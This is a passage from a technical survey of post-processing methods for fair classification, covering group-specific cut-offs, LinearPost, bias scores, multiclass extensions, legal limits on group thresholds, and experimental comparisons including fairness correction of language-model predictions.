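Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, in which an applicant with $\eta = 0.7$ counts on average as 0.7 of a repayer. If $p_k^+$ is the share of all applicants who belong to group $k$ and would repay, the rate is the total of $h\eta$ over the group divided by $p_k^+$. Charging a price $\lambda$ for the gap between the two groups' rates reduces the value of accepting someone from group $k$ to $2\eta - 1 - c_k\eta$, where

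$$c_A = \frac{\lambda}{p_A^+}, \qquad c_B = -\frac{\lambda}{p_B^+}.$$

The bank accepts when this value is positive, which means

$$\eta > \frac{1}{2 - c_k}.$$

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) derives the same cut-off for data with biased labels. The table compares it with the cut-offs for two other criteria. In each row, $c_k$ is $\lambda$ divided by the share in the second column, with a minus sign for group B.

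| Rate to equalise | Share that divides $\lambda$ | Accept when $2\eta - 1$ exceeds | Cut-off on $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Everyone in the group | $c_k$ | $(1 + c_k)/2$ |
| True positive rate | The group's repayers | $c_k\,\eta$ | $1/(2 - c_k)$ |
| False positive rate | The group's defaulters | $c_k\,(1-\eta)$ | $(1 + c_k)/(2 + c_k)$ |

In the uniform example, where $\eta$ runs from 0 to 1 in A and from 0 to 0.6 in B, equal opportunity gives $c_A = 0.4$ and $c_B = -0.667$, so the cut-offs are 0.625 in A and 0.375 in B, the same as under parity. The two criteria coincide here because B's distribution is a scaled-down copy of A's. If $\eta$ ran from 0.2 to 0.6 in B, parity would need cut-offs of 0.571 and 0.429, and equal opportunity would need 0.619 and 0.403.

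A bank can check acceptance rates without knowing who repays. To compare true positive rates without labels, it must add up estimated probabilities, which therefore have to be accurate as well as correctly ordered. Suppose the model's estimates are correct in A, but it reports $0.15 + \eta/2$ instead of $\eta$ for everyone in B. The order within B and the group's average of 0.3 are still correct. Using these estimates, the bank would set cut-offs of 0.708 in A and 0.336 in B and conclude that it accepts 50% of the repayers in each group. It would actually accept 50% of them in A and 62% in B.

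Calibrating the scores within each group would prevent this error. If the bank has labelled data, it can instead measure the true positive rates directly, as Hardt and colleagues do with ROC curves. It then needs only the order of the scores within each group, because the best rule is still a cut-off in each group.

### Equalised odds

Equalised odds constrains two rates, so each applicant has two weights. The bank accepts when

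$$2\eta - 1 > a_k\,\eta + b_k\,(1-\eta),$$

where $a_k$ comes from the true positive rates and $b_k$ from the false positive rates. If $2 - a_k + b_k$ is positive, this is a cut-off at $(1 + b_k)/(2 - a_k + b_k)$. If both constants make the two sides equal for every $\eta$, the whole group is tied.

Such a tie occurs in the uniform example, although no two applicants in a group have the same score. At any true positive rate, group A has a lower false positive rate than group B, because its scores separate repayers from defaulters better. A cut-off in A therefore cannot match a cut-off in B on both rates unless both accept everybody or both accept nobody. Otherwise, equalising the odds requires making worse decisions about A.

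The most accurate solution uses a cut-off of 0.391 in B. In A, the bank can use a cut-off of 0.393 and accept a random 68% of the people above it, which would turn away some who are nearly certain to repay. Any other rule for A that produces the same two rates has the same error. The bank could avoid randomness by accepting only people with $\eta$ between about 0.490 and 0.903, but this would turn away the people most likely to repay.

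| Rule | Repayers accepted in A and B | Defaulters accepted in A and B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 75% and 31% | 25% and 11% | 26.7% |
| Equal opportunity | 61% and 61% | 14% and 27% | 28.75% |
| Equalised odds | 57% and 57% | 25% and 25% | 32.0% |

At this solution $a_A = 1$ and $b_A = -1$, so the value of accepting anyone from A is zero. The formula then doesn't determine whom to accept in A, and the bank has to work that out from the required rates.

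Plain cut-offs can satisfy equalised odds if the groups' ROC curves cross, because both groups can operate at the crossing point, although another common point may be more accurate. Hardt and colleagues show that the best attainable curve under equalised odds is the lower of the groups' curves at every point. They see this as a useful incentive, because a lender can improve its results only by predicting better for the group it currently predicts worst.

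### The 2020 claim to cover these criteria

Alabdulmohsin says that his method can accommodate equalised odds as well as statistical parity. His criterion requires equal rates for the sensitive class and everyone else within each constrained subset of the population. This gives equal opportunity if repayers are the only constrained subset, and equalised odds if defaulters are a second one.

The definitions are correct, but the algorithm cannot use them as stated. Its decision rule uses the multiplier for the applicant's subset, so the bank would need to know in advance whether the applicant will repay, which is what the classifier is meant to predict. The 2020 experiments could not reveal this problem because they test only parity between women and men within racial groups, and race is known in advance. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic claim guarantees only for statistical parity.

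To satisfy equal opportunity, the bank can fit the adjustments on past applicants who repaid, then apply them to everybody. This equalises the true positive rates, but the rule is not quite optimal, because the fit does not account for the defaulters whom the rule will also accept. In the uniform example, the covariance version would set cut-offs of 0.588 and 0.353. Both groups would have a true positive rate of 65%, and the error would be 28.9%, compared with 28.75% for the optimal rule. The fit would also need labels, which the original method does not.

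The repair does not work for equalised odds, because fitting on repayers and fitting on defaulters give different sets of cut-offs, and the bank cannot tell which set applies to a new applicant.

A better fix is to replace the unknown label with its probability. For equal opportunity, the bank could minimise the average of $\xi_\gamma(f_i - m w_i)$, as in the covariance version. For members of A, $w_i$ is the estimated repayment probability divided by $p_A^+$. For members of B, it is the negative of the estimated repayment probability divided by $p_B^+$. The function is still convex in $m$, and its slope is zero when the estimated true positive rates are equal.

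### LinearPost

Xian and Zhao apply this idea to a wide range of criteria. In their method, LinearPost, a group can be any set of people whose membership a model can predict, including "members of A who would repay".

1. Train one model to estimate the risk $r(x,y)$, the chance that decision $y$ is wrong for an applicant with features $x$. Train another to estimate $g(x,k)$, the chance that the applicant belongs to group $k$.
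2. On unlabelled data, solve a linear program that minimises the average risk while keeping the groups' rates within the permitted gap. Its multipliers give a weight $w(y,k)$ for each combination of decision and group.
3. For a new applicant, choose the decision with the smallest value of

$$r(x,y) + \sum_k g(x,k)\,w(y,k).$$

Equalised odds between A and B uses four groups, one for each combination of A or B with repayment or default. An applicant from A with $\eta = 0.7$ belongs to "A, would repay" with probability 0.7 and to "A, would default" with probability 0.3. If the bank knows who is in A, the repayment model already gives these probabilities, so the bank doesn't need a second model.

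The rule then reduces to the cut-offs above. The paper's cut-off formulas have the signs of the weights reversed, but the algorithm uses the general rule, which is correct. In the experiments, the random noise that breaks ties is about one ten-thousandth of a typical risk, so it hardly ever affects a clear decision. But when equalised odds leaves a whole group nearly tied, the noise randomises decisions across the group, which is one way to reach the required rates.

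The groups can also overlap, so the bank can require parity by sex and by race at the same time. If the bank later wants a different overall acceptance rate, it has to solve the program again, because shifting the cut-offs of a finished rule does not preserve fairness.

### Bias scores

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, start from the unconstrained decisions and ask which ones to reverse. Reversing a decision costs $|2\eta - 1|$ in expected accuracy. It also changes the gap between groups by an amount $f(x)$, which is positive when the reversal lowers A's rate relative to B's. The bias score is the ratio

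$$s(x) = \frac{f(x)}{|2\eta(x) - 1|},$$

so it measures the change in the gap per unit of accuracy lost. When A has the higher acceptance rate, the bank reverses the decisions with the highest scores until the gap is small enough.

In the uniform example, with known groups and statistical parity, $f$ is 2 for accepted members of A and rejected members of B. An accepted applicant from A has a score of 20 if $\eta = 0.55$ and a score of 5 if $\eta = 0.7$. Reversing every decision with a score above 8 moves the cut-offs to 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B, and gives the best parity rule. This fits a finding on university admissions, cited by Chen and colleagues, that efforts to close a gap mostly affect applicants of borderline ability.

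The threshold for $s$ has to be chosen using the data. Chen and colleagues try every score that occurs in a labelled validation set. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which applies the method to a vendor's early-warning system for students, searches 100 values between −5 and 5. In the uniform example, the right threshold is 8, which is outside that range. At a threshold of 5, the cut-offs would be 0.7 and 0.3, and the bank would accept 30% of A and 50% of B. Mild corrections need large thresholds, so searching a fixed range can force the bank to overcorrect.

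Equal opportunity needs one score, where $f$ measures the effect on true positive rates. Equalised odds needs two scores, and the bank reverses a decision when $z_0 s_0(x) + z_1 s_1(x) > 1$. To find $z_0$ and $z_1$, Chen and colleagues plot a sample of applicants by their two scores, draw a line through every pair of points and keep the most accurate line that satisfies the constraint. With 5,000 points there are about 12.5 million lines. A faster version tries only a fixed set of directions.

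For equalised odds, no single ranking of applicants can determine which decisions to reverse as the permitted gap shrinks. In a simulated example, the method reversed some decisions when the permitted gap was 0.15 but left them unchanged when it was 0.01.

The theorem behind this method assumes that the scores have a continuous joint distribution, which rules out ties. This assumption fails for equalised odds with known groups, even when $\eta$ is continuous. Within each group, both scores are functions of $\eta$ alone, and all members lie on one straight line. If the best rule's boundary runs along that line, as for group A in the example above, the whole group is tied. The reversal rule then amounts to a single cut-off in A, whatever its weights, and cannot produce the required rates.

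### More than two classes

Many models predict one of several classes, such as job titles. Statistical parity then requires each class to be predicted at the same rate in every group. Equalised odds is far more demanding. With 28 job titles, it requires 784 rates to be the same for women and men, one for each pair of true and predicted title. Xian and Zhao handle such a case with a linear program that has 3,136 fairness constraints.

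Running RTO on each class separately and then rescaling each person's probabilities to add up to 1 can fail to give parity. *A Reduction to Binary Approach for Debiasing Multiclass Datasets* (Alabdulmohsin, Schrouff and Koyejo, 2022) gives an example with three classes, where the separate corrections give both groups average values of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. These add up to 1.25, so they are not valid probabilities. After rescaling, the third class has an average probability of 50% in one group and 40% in the other.

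Their method repeats the two steps until the results agree. In each round it

1. corrects every class separately with RTO;
2. makes each person's values add up to 1 by spreading any excess or shortfall equally over the classes;
3. records the difference between the two sets of values and uses it to change the targets for the next round.

This is an instance of the alternating direction method of multipliers, a standard way to split an optimisation problem into smaller ones. It converges to the best solution, usually within 50 to 100 rounds. The step for each class has the same form as RTO's problem with a width $\gamma$ greater than 1. An interval this wide is suitable because the method needs adjusted probabilities rather than yes-or-no decisions.

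Alabdulmohsin and colleagues apply the correction to the training labels instead of a finished model's outputs. The new model can make predictions without group membership, but having to retrain loses the main practical advantage of post-processing. The method covers only statistical parity. In their experiments the simple shortcut did about as well in most settings, despite the example above.

Zhang and colleagues extend the unconstrained approach to many classes and several criteria. Each class $i$ gets an adjusted score, and without smoothing the rule picks the class with the highest one. For statistical parity the adjusted score is

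$$\beta_i(x) = \eta_i(x) + \sum_a \lambda_{i,a}\left(1 - \frac{p_a(x)}{\omega_a}\right),$$

where $\eta_i(x)$ is the probability of class $i$, $p_a(x)$ the probability that the person belongs to group $a$, and $\omega_a$ that group's share of the population. If group $a$ receives class $i$ too often, a positive $\lambda_{i,a}$ lowers the score of that class for people who probably belong to the group.

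The entropy term makes the rule choose at random based on these scores, picking class $i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta_i/\tau)$, where a larger $\tau$ gives more randomness. Suppose a person is known to belong to a group that makes up half the population, and the model gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 for three classes. If the multiplier for this group and the first class is 0.1 and all others are zero, the adjusted scores are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.15. With $\tau = 0.02$, the rule picks the second class 92% of the time and the first 8% of the time.

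To find the multipliers, the method minimises the average of

$$\tau \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{\beta_i(x)}{\tau}\right)$$

plus the permitted gap times the sum of the multipliers' absolute values. The function is convex and needs no constraints for fairness. With two classes, its first part is a smoothed hinge much like RTO's $\xi_\gamma$, and the second part does the same job as the slack term in RTO.

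Making $\tau$ smaller reduces one source of error and increases another, as with $\gamma$ in RTO's original error bound. With $m$ classes, randomisation adds at most $\tau \log m$ to the error, or 2.2 percentage points in the example. Inaccurate probabilities and limited data add at most an amount that grows as $1/\tau$. With the best choice of $\tau$, the total is of the order of the square root of those inaccuracies.

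### Equal repayment rates

LinearPost cannot handle sufficiency, because sufficiency compares repayment rates among accepted applicants, and who is accepted depends on the rule. Benger and Ligett therefore take a different approach. Scores that are calibrated within each group satisfy sufficiency, but applying a cut-off to them usually breaks it, even if the scores are the true probabilities. In the uniform example, with a single cut-off of 1/2, 75% of accepted applicants repay in group A and 55% in group B.

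Separate cut-offs cannot satisfy the criterion in this example. For any cut-off, the repayment rate of those accepted exceeds that of those rejected by 50 percentage points in A and by 30 points in B. The bank must therefore reduce the difference in A, either by deciding partly at random or by rejecting some people while accepting others with lower probabilities of repayment.

Benger and Ligett show how to do this in general for scores with finitely many values. For each group, they first find the pairs of repayment rates, one for accepted and one for rejected applicants, that a rule can achieve. At a fixed acceptance rate, a cut-off, with random decisions at one score if necessary, gives the largest difference between the two rates. Mixing the cut-off with random decisions that accept people at the same rate moves both repayment rates towards the group's average. The bank then looks for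 the most accurate pair that every group can achieve.

For instance, the bank could keep the cut-off of 1/2 in B, where 55% of accepted and 25% of rejected applicants repay. To match these figures, it would have to accept 83% of A. It could use a cut-off for 60% of the group and decide at random for the other 40%, or reject only those with $\eta$ between 1/6 and 1/3. Either way, the error would be 35%, compared with 26.7% for a single cut-off.

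The only way to reduce this error while keeping sufficiency is to accept fewer people from B. The error falls towards 33.3% as B's acceptance rate approaches zero, so the most accurate rules under this criterion would accept about two thirds of A and almost nobody from B, the poorer group. Sufficiency is often considered compatible with accuracy, but this is true only for scores, not for decisions.

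### Decisions without the group

A bank that does not know applicants' groups can estimate them from other features. Let $q_A(x)$ and $q_B(x)$ be the probabilities that an applicant with features $x$ belongs to A or B. The gap in acceptance rates is then

$$E\left[h(x)\left(\frac{q_A(x)}{p_A} - \frac{q_B(x)}{p_B}\right)\right].$$

The expression in the inner brackets is the new weight. Substituting it into the general rule gives the cut-off

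$$t(x) = q_A(x)\,t_A + q_B(x)\,t_B.$$

Here $t_A$ and $t_B$ depend on $\lambda$ in the same way as when the bank knows the groups. Each applicant's cut-off is an average of the two, weighted by the probabilities that the applicant belongs to each group. Menon and Williamson proved this applicant-specific form in 2017. They also derived the version for equal opportunity, which measures the fairness term among repayers instead of all applicants and so requires the joint probability of group membership and repayment.

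Suppose equal numbers of applicants come from two districts. Applicants in the north are 80% group A and 20% group B, and the south has the reverse mix. Repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the north and from 0 to 0.6 in the south, and within each district repayment does not depend on group. Applying a single cut-off of 1/2 to these probabilities gives A an acceptance rate 20 percentage points higher than B's.

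If the bank knows each applicant's group, cut-offs of 0.575 for A and 0.425 for B achieve parity and add 0.75 points of error. If it knows only the district, parity requires equal acceptance rates in the two districts. The formula gives $t_A = 0.708$ and $t_B = 0.292$, which average to cut-offs of 0.625 in the north and 0.375 in the south. These cut-offs add 2.08 points of error, nearly three times as much.

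It also gives some people cut-offs that the fairness constraint was hardly meant to produce. A member of B in the north faces a cut-off of 0.625, higher than under the original rule, while a member of A in the south faces one of only 0.375.

### When the group predictions are wrong

If the group predictions are wrong, the bank can miss a gap in acceptance rates. Suppose all members of B in the north have repayment probabilities below 1/2, but the model still gives every northerner a 20% chance of belonging to B, which is right on average for the district. With the cut-offs above, the bank would estimate an acceptance rate of 37.5% for both groups, but the actual rates would be 45% for A and 30% for B.

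Xian and Zhao bound this hidden gap. It disappears if the group predictions are right on average among people with the same risk estimate and predicted group probabilities. Otherwise, the actual gap exceeds the permitted one by at most an amount that measures how far the predictions are from meeting that condition. In the district example, the bound is 20 points and the actual gap is 15.

Wrong group predictions can also reduce accuracy. If $\alpha$ is the permitted gap and $\varepsilon$ is the relative error in the group predictions, the bound on the extra risk is proportional to $\varepsilon/(\alpha + \varepsilon)$. At exact parity ($\alpha = 0$), this ratio is 1 for any $\varepsilon > 0$, so the bound is uninformative.

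The bias-score method is safer in this respect because it chooses its threshold on validation data with known groups, where the bank would see the 15-point gap and correct it. The bank therefore needs the true groups for some past applicants, but not for new ones. Chen and colleagues' bound on the remaining gap depends only on the size of the validation set. Poor predictions still reduce accuracy, by up to the order of the square root of their average error.

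Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, avoid predicting the group. They run a trained model twice for each applicant, once with each value of the group attribute, and average the two scores. This removes the attribute's direct effect but not the effect of features correlated with it. In the district example, the model's score does not depend on the group once the district is known, so averaging would change nothing and the 20-point gap would remain. On three standard datasets, the method reduced the parity gap by at most 38%.

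### Legal limits

US law explicitly forbids group cut-offs in tests used to select people for jobs or promotions. Under section 703(l) of the Civil Rights Act, which Congress added in 1991, an employer may not adjust scores, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. RTO subtracts a different number from each group's scores, so using it on a hiring test would appear to break this rule directly. The provision does not mention cut-offs based on predicted group membership.

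The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex, marital status and several other characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. It has no separate provision on cut-offs, but a lender that set different standards for applicants because of their race would take an obvious legal risk.

In the European Union, the first obstacle is often access to data on group membership. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health, with some exceptions. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. Providers must restrict access to the sensitive data, may not pass them to others,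 and must delete them once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that deploy them.

These conditions fit a method that uses sensitive data once, to set the threshold for a group-blind rule. They fit group-specific cut-offs less well, because the bank would need every new applicant's group for as long as it used the rule. The AI Act's permission also covers only the use of the data, and equality law governs whether a bank may apply different cut-offs to different groups.

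## Measured accuracy and disparity

Alabdulmohsin tested his method on one public dataset in 2020, and he and Lucic tested RTO on several more in 2021. In their results, RTO equalises acceptance rates well, but it is unclear how it compares with a direct threshold search on the same scores. Larger and more recent studies test other kinds of post-processing.

### The 2020 test

Alabdulmohsin used the Adult dataset of 48,842 American census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. He post-processed a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network for parity between women and men, and reported that the test error rose from 34.1% to 35.0%.

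The 2020 paper's error rates are hard to believe and are best ignored. Only about 24% of the people in Adult earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone has an error rate of about 24%. The paper also reports that women receive 47% of the random forest's positive predictions, although they make up 33% of the data. The model would then be 1.8 times as likely to predict a high income for a woman as for a man, whereas men in the data are nearly three times as likely as women to have one. The 2021 paper reports an error of 14.3% for a random forest on the same dataset.

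In the 2020 test, parity across the whole population also increased the disparity between women and men among American Indians, for all three classifiers. This can easily happen regardless of what went wrong with the error rates, because a single pair of adjustments shifts the balance between the sexes in the same direction in every racial group, even where the rates were already similar. Fitting the adjustments separately within each racial group largely removed the disparities.

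### RTO against earlier methods

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021) used three datasets. The first was Adult. The second had 30,000 records of credit-card clients, and the researchers deliberately biased its training data, as described earlier. The third was CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict whether annotators had called the person attractive. The researchers stress that they do not endorse this task and chose it because the models' predictions differ by sex.

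The experiments required exact parity between women and men. They compared RTO with the method of Hardt and colleagues and with Agarwal and colleagues' reduction method, which retrains the model repeatedly. The reduction method was not run on CelebA. Gaps in the table are differences in acceptance rates on test data, and accuracies are percentages.

| Data and model | Gap before | Gap with RTO | Accuracy before | RTO | Hardt and colleagues | Reduction |
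|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.38 | 0.01 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 81.0 | 83.9 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 0.24 | 0.02 | 86.8 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 80.2 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.29 | 0.01 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 79.7 | 83.5 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.39 | 0.01 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 79.4 | 83.3 |
| Credit cards, random forest | 0.07 | 0.01 | 81.2 | 81.8 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Credit cards, nearest neighbours | 0.10 | 0.01 | 79.6 | 80.4 | 78.7 | 79.5 |
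| Credit cards, neural network | 0.13 | 0.01 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 78.8 | 81.3 |
| Credit cards, logistic regression | 0.12 | 0.01 | 80.6 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 80.5 |
| CelebA, ResNet50 from scratch | 0.43 | 0.01 | 77.8 | 71.3 | 65.9 | – |
| CelebA, ResNet50 pretrained | 0.40 | 0.02 | 79.7 | 71.7 | 67.5 | – |
| CelebA, MobileNet from scratch | 0.35 | 0.01 | 76.9 | 71.8 | 66.4 | – |
| CelebA, MobileNet pretrained | 0.38 | 0.002 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 67.5 | – |

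RTO and the method of Hardt and colleagues both reduced every gap to 0.02 or less, but RTO was more accurate for all 12 models, by 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points. Although RTO never retrains the model, it was more accurate than the reduction in five of eight cases, tied in two and slightly less accurate in one.

The original gaps on Adult look too large. A gap of 0.38 means the random forest predicted a high income for at least 38% of one sex, but only about 30% of the men and about 11% of the women in Adult have one. Accurate models on this dataset usually predict a high income for fewer people than actually have one. The researchers may have coded decisions as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, which would double every gap. The corrected gaps are small with either coding.

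Two other baselines make no random decisions. One of them, shift inference, treats bias as a change in the data and multiplies the model's probabilities by a correction factor, which does not set the acceptance rates directly. It left gaps of 0.08 to 0.18 on the two tabular datasets and 0.24 to 0.38 on CelebA. It widened the gap for three of the four credit-card models.

The reject-option method moves the two groups' cut-offs away from 1/2 by the same distance, in opposite directions. These are the best parity cut-offs when the groups are of equal size and the scores are accurate. The method left parity gaps of 0.08 for nearest neighbours on Adult and 0.08 to 0.15 for three of the four CelebA networks. For the other eight models, the gap was 0.02 or less. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic left the method out of their accuracy comparison because of its failures on the first four models. Including it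 for the other eight would have shown whether RTO is more accurate than a simple deterministic threshold rule.

### Why the threshold search lost

The poor accuracy of the method by Hardt and colleagues is surprising because, given the same scores, an exact search finds the most accurate mixture of cut-offs with equal acceptance rates on its fitting sample. RTO could do slightly better on new data by luck, but a five-point lead is far too large to be luck on a dataset the size of CelebA.

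The likely explanation is that the search had no access to the scores. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic ran it from version 0.4.6 of Fairlearn, which normally gave it only yes-or-no decisions, so it could equalise the rates only by reversing some of those decisions at random.

The CelebA results allow a rough test. Suppose a model has accuracy $a$ and its acceptance rates differ by $g$. If the two groups are about the same size, closing the gap means reversing decisions for a share $g/2$ of all people. If those decisions are as accurate as the rest, each reversal costs $2a-1$ in expected accuracy, so the total loss is

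$$\frac{g}{2}(2a-1).$$

| CelebA model | Predicted loss with yes-or-no decisions | Loss with Hardt and colleagues | Loss with RTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 from scratch | 12.0 | 11.9 | 6.5 |
| ResNet50 pretrained | 11.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| MobileNet from scratch | 9.4 | 10.5 | 5.1 |
| MobileNet pretrained | 11.1 | 11.8 | 6.5 |

The predicted losses are close to the measured ones for the method of Hardt and colleagues. The same formula, adjusted for group size, fits the Adult results poorly, perhaps partly because the gaps there are doubtful. The explanation is also unconfirmed because the 2021 paper does not state whether the search received labels or scores. If it received labels, the lead of 1.2 to 5.4 points shows the value of having scores and is no evidence that fitted adjustments beat a direct threshold search.

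### Larger pretrained models

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic also ran 768 experiments to test whether parity is easier to achieve with larger models and more pretraining data. They took 16 pretrained image models and trained a linear classifier on each model's features for 12 tasks, using 10%, 20%, 50% or all of the task's data. Seven tasks were CelebA attributes such as smiling, and five were objects in photographs of people, such as a handbag or a skateboard. Models with more parameters generally had lower error after RTO. They compared pretraining datasets for four architectures, and the largest dataset, with 300 million images, gave the best results.

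The RTO paper concludes that the method is particularly effective at scale. But the experiments compare the models' errors after correction, and a larger model would probably have been more accurate without any correction. To show that parity reduces accuracy less at scale, the paper would have to compare each model's accuracy before and after correction. The CelebA table does this for two architectures, and the result is the opposite. Pretraining raised the accuracy loss from 6.5 to 8.0 points for ResNet50 and from 5.1 to 6.5 points for MobileNet. The pretrained models were still slightly more accurate after correction because their lead had been larger before it.

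### Eleven thousand models

Unequal comparisons like the one with Fairlearn are common in this field. Cruz and Hardt designed a much larger study to avoid two kinds. First, a new fairness method often starts from a better model than the post-processing baseline, so its advantage may have nothing to do with fairness. Second, researchers often require exact equality from post-processing while allowing the new method some slack.

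The experiments used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and a smaller medical survey with 49,075 records. The tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance. On each dataset, 1,000 models were trained, 50 for each of 20 methods, with randomly chosen settings. The methods were four ordinary kinds of model and 16 combinations of these with five fairness methods, two that alter the data and three that alter the training. The fairness criterion was equalised odds between racial groups. The American Community Survey tasks were run with four groups and again with two, which together with the medical survey made 11 scenarios and 11,000 models.

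Unprocessing is a way to compare models on equal terms. Suppose model A is accurate but unfair, and model B, trained with a fairness constraint, is fairer but less accurate, so neither is better on both measures. Unprocessing sets a cut-off on B's scores for each group to maximise accuracy alone, which undoes the constraint's effect on B's decisions. If A is still more accurate than the unprocessed B, then A's scores are probably better, and post-processing A to B's original level of fairness should make it at least as accurate as B.

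In each of the 11 scenarios, Cruz and Hardt picked the model with the highest accuracy on validation data before post-processing, ignoring fairness. They then post-processed it repeatedly, varying the permitted gap in steps of 0.01. On test data, this single model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals.

Training with a fairness method still produced better scores in three of the five survey tasks with four groups. In those tasks, the winning model, which Cruz and Hardt chose for accuracy alone, had been trained with such a method. Extra computation may partly explain this, since one of the training methods took about ten times as long as the plain model. Solving the post-processing problem usually took a few seconds.

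Some of the scenarios are weak tests. With two groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 0.01 on two of the survey tasks, so there was almost nothing to correct. On the medical data the confidence intervals were wide, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage for another method. The study covers only tabular data and equalised odds, and it did not test RTO. It therefore supports setting group thresholds on the best available scores, but it does not show which algorithm to use to find them.

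### Training a model for post-processing

Sakata and Fukuchi argue that post-processing an ordinary model often loses too much accuracy. Their 2026 method trains the model so that later threshold changes reduce accuracy less. They report that on real datasets it consistently beat FairBayes, which uses the same threshold search with ordinary training, and was competitive with methods that retrain the model for each permitted gap between groups.

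If the ordinary model's scores were the true probabilities and there were no ties, FairBayes would already give the most accurate rule at every permitted gap, so any real advantage of the new method must come from errors in those scores. This is compatible with the findings of Cruz and Hardt, who think the best models for tabular data come close to the true probabilities. Applying unprocessing to the new method would be a useful way to see whether its scores are more accurate in general or only better suited to a parity constraint.

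### Several criteria at once

Jiang and Dobriban measured how much performance is lost when several fairness criteria are imposed together. One of their datasets was the survey's income task, with five racial groups. They trained a neural network on 30% of the data, fitted the post-processing on 35% and tested on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. They also fitted an "oracle" rule on the test data to find the best possible result. In the table, precision is the share of people predicted to have a high income who do have one.

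| Rule for the income task | Accuracy | Gap in acceptance rates | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| LinearPost, parity only | 78% | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Jiang and Dobriban, four criteria | 69% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Oracle, four criteria | 69% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Parity alone was cheap. LinearPost cut the acceptance gap from 0.25 to 0.06 for about one point of accuracy, and also reduced the gap in true positive rates. But it increased the gap in precision from 0.23 to 0.35. Requiring similar precision and similar false positive rates as well cost another nine points. The oracle lost just as much, so with these scores a better algorithm would not have helped. (The target for every gap was 0.05, and Jiang and Dobriban count 0.07 as a success because it is within two standard deviations.)

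The paper describes its method as changing few predictions, about 3% on this task. But accuracy fell by ten points, so at least 10% of the original model's decisions must have changed. The 3% counts only the random changes made after the group cut-offs are in place.

The pattern was similar on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. The uncorrected model was 68% accurate, compared with 67% for LinearPost with parity alone and 61% for the four-criteria rule. Cruz and Hardt avoided this dataset because other researchers had found that it contained measurement bias and features that give away the label.

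In a third experiment, on the income task, Jiang and Dobriban required the true positive rate, precision and the error rate among rejected people to each differ by at most 0.10 between groups. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, and the acceptance gap doubled to 0.48. Predicting a low income for everyone would be more accurate, at about 63%, although precision is undefined for a rule that accepts nobody.

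### Closed language models

Many organisations now make predictions by prompting a language model that they cannot retrain, which is the situation post-processing suits best. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, tested post-processing with GPT-4o and three models with downloadable weights. They described each case in words, asked a multiple-choice question such as whether the person earns more than $50,000, and recorded the model's probability for each answer. Since their decision rule had no access to a person's group, they also prompted the model to predict the group.

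Xian and colleagues used labelled examples to calibrate these probabilities, then passed them to LinearPost or to one of two methods that train a small fair classifier. The five datasets included Adult, COMPAS, online comments and short biographies labelled with one of 28 occupations. The fair classifiers generally achieved better trade-offs than the uncorrected predictions. The main results summarise each trade-off curve by the area under it, so they do not give the accuracy at a particular gap.

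On Adult, with the two Llama models, using the language model's predictions worked best with fewer than about 1,000 labelled examples. With more data, a classifier trained on the original table did better, and with the most data, one trained on the language model's internal representations did best. The predictions reduce each person to four numbers, compared with 97 columns in the table and at least 4,096 in the internal representation. Four numbers are easy to learn from, but they leave out information that a classifier could use if it had more training data.

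Leaving out the group predictions made the results worse in nearly all cases. One exception was COMPAS, where the model predicted race poorly and its predictions added little. Another was the biographies, where the occupation probabilities alone predicted a person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 88%.

A bank that knows each applicant's group could skip this step. For statistical parity, it would need only the calibrated probability of repayment and could use RTO or a sort directly. But some services return only the chosen answer, without a probability. In that case, Xian and colleagues suggest estimating the probability by asking the same question several times and counting the answers. This would produce many tied scores, so exact parity would usually require random decisions.

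### An early-warning system for students

In the tests so far, methods are compared by gaps and accuracy. *Fairness Theatre*, a September 2026 study of a college in Ontario, also examines how the corrections affect students. The college buys software that predicts which new students will complete their programme, and advisers contact those predicted to fail. The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a replica from 168,550 student records and treated it as a closed system. They wrote their own versions of six published post-processing methods and tested them on 42,138 students.

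The replica predicted success for 75.6% of domestic students and 91.6% of international students. The table shows how each method changed these rates when applied to residency.

| Method | Domestic | International | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.6% | 91.6% | – |
| One tuned cut-off for everyone | 79.4% | 91.6% | 942 |
| Separate model for each group | 75.6% | 91.6% | 0 |
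| Reject option | 71.3% | 92.1% | 1,141 |
| Bias scores | 75.6% | 91.2% | 76 |
| Bias mitigation | 75.6% | 95.6% | 706 |
| Group quantiles, target 50% | 47.0% | 43.6% | 15,485 |

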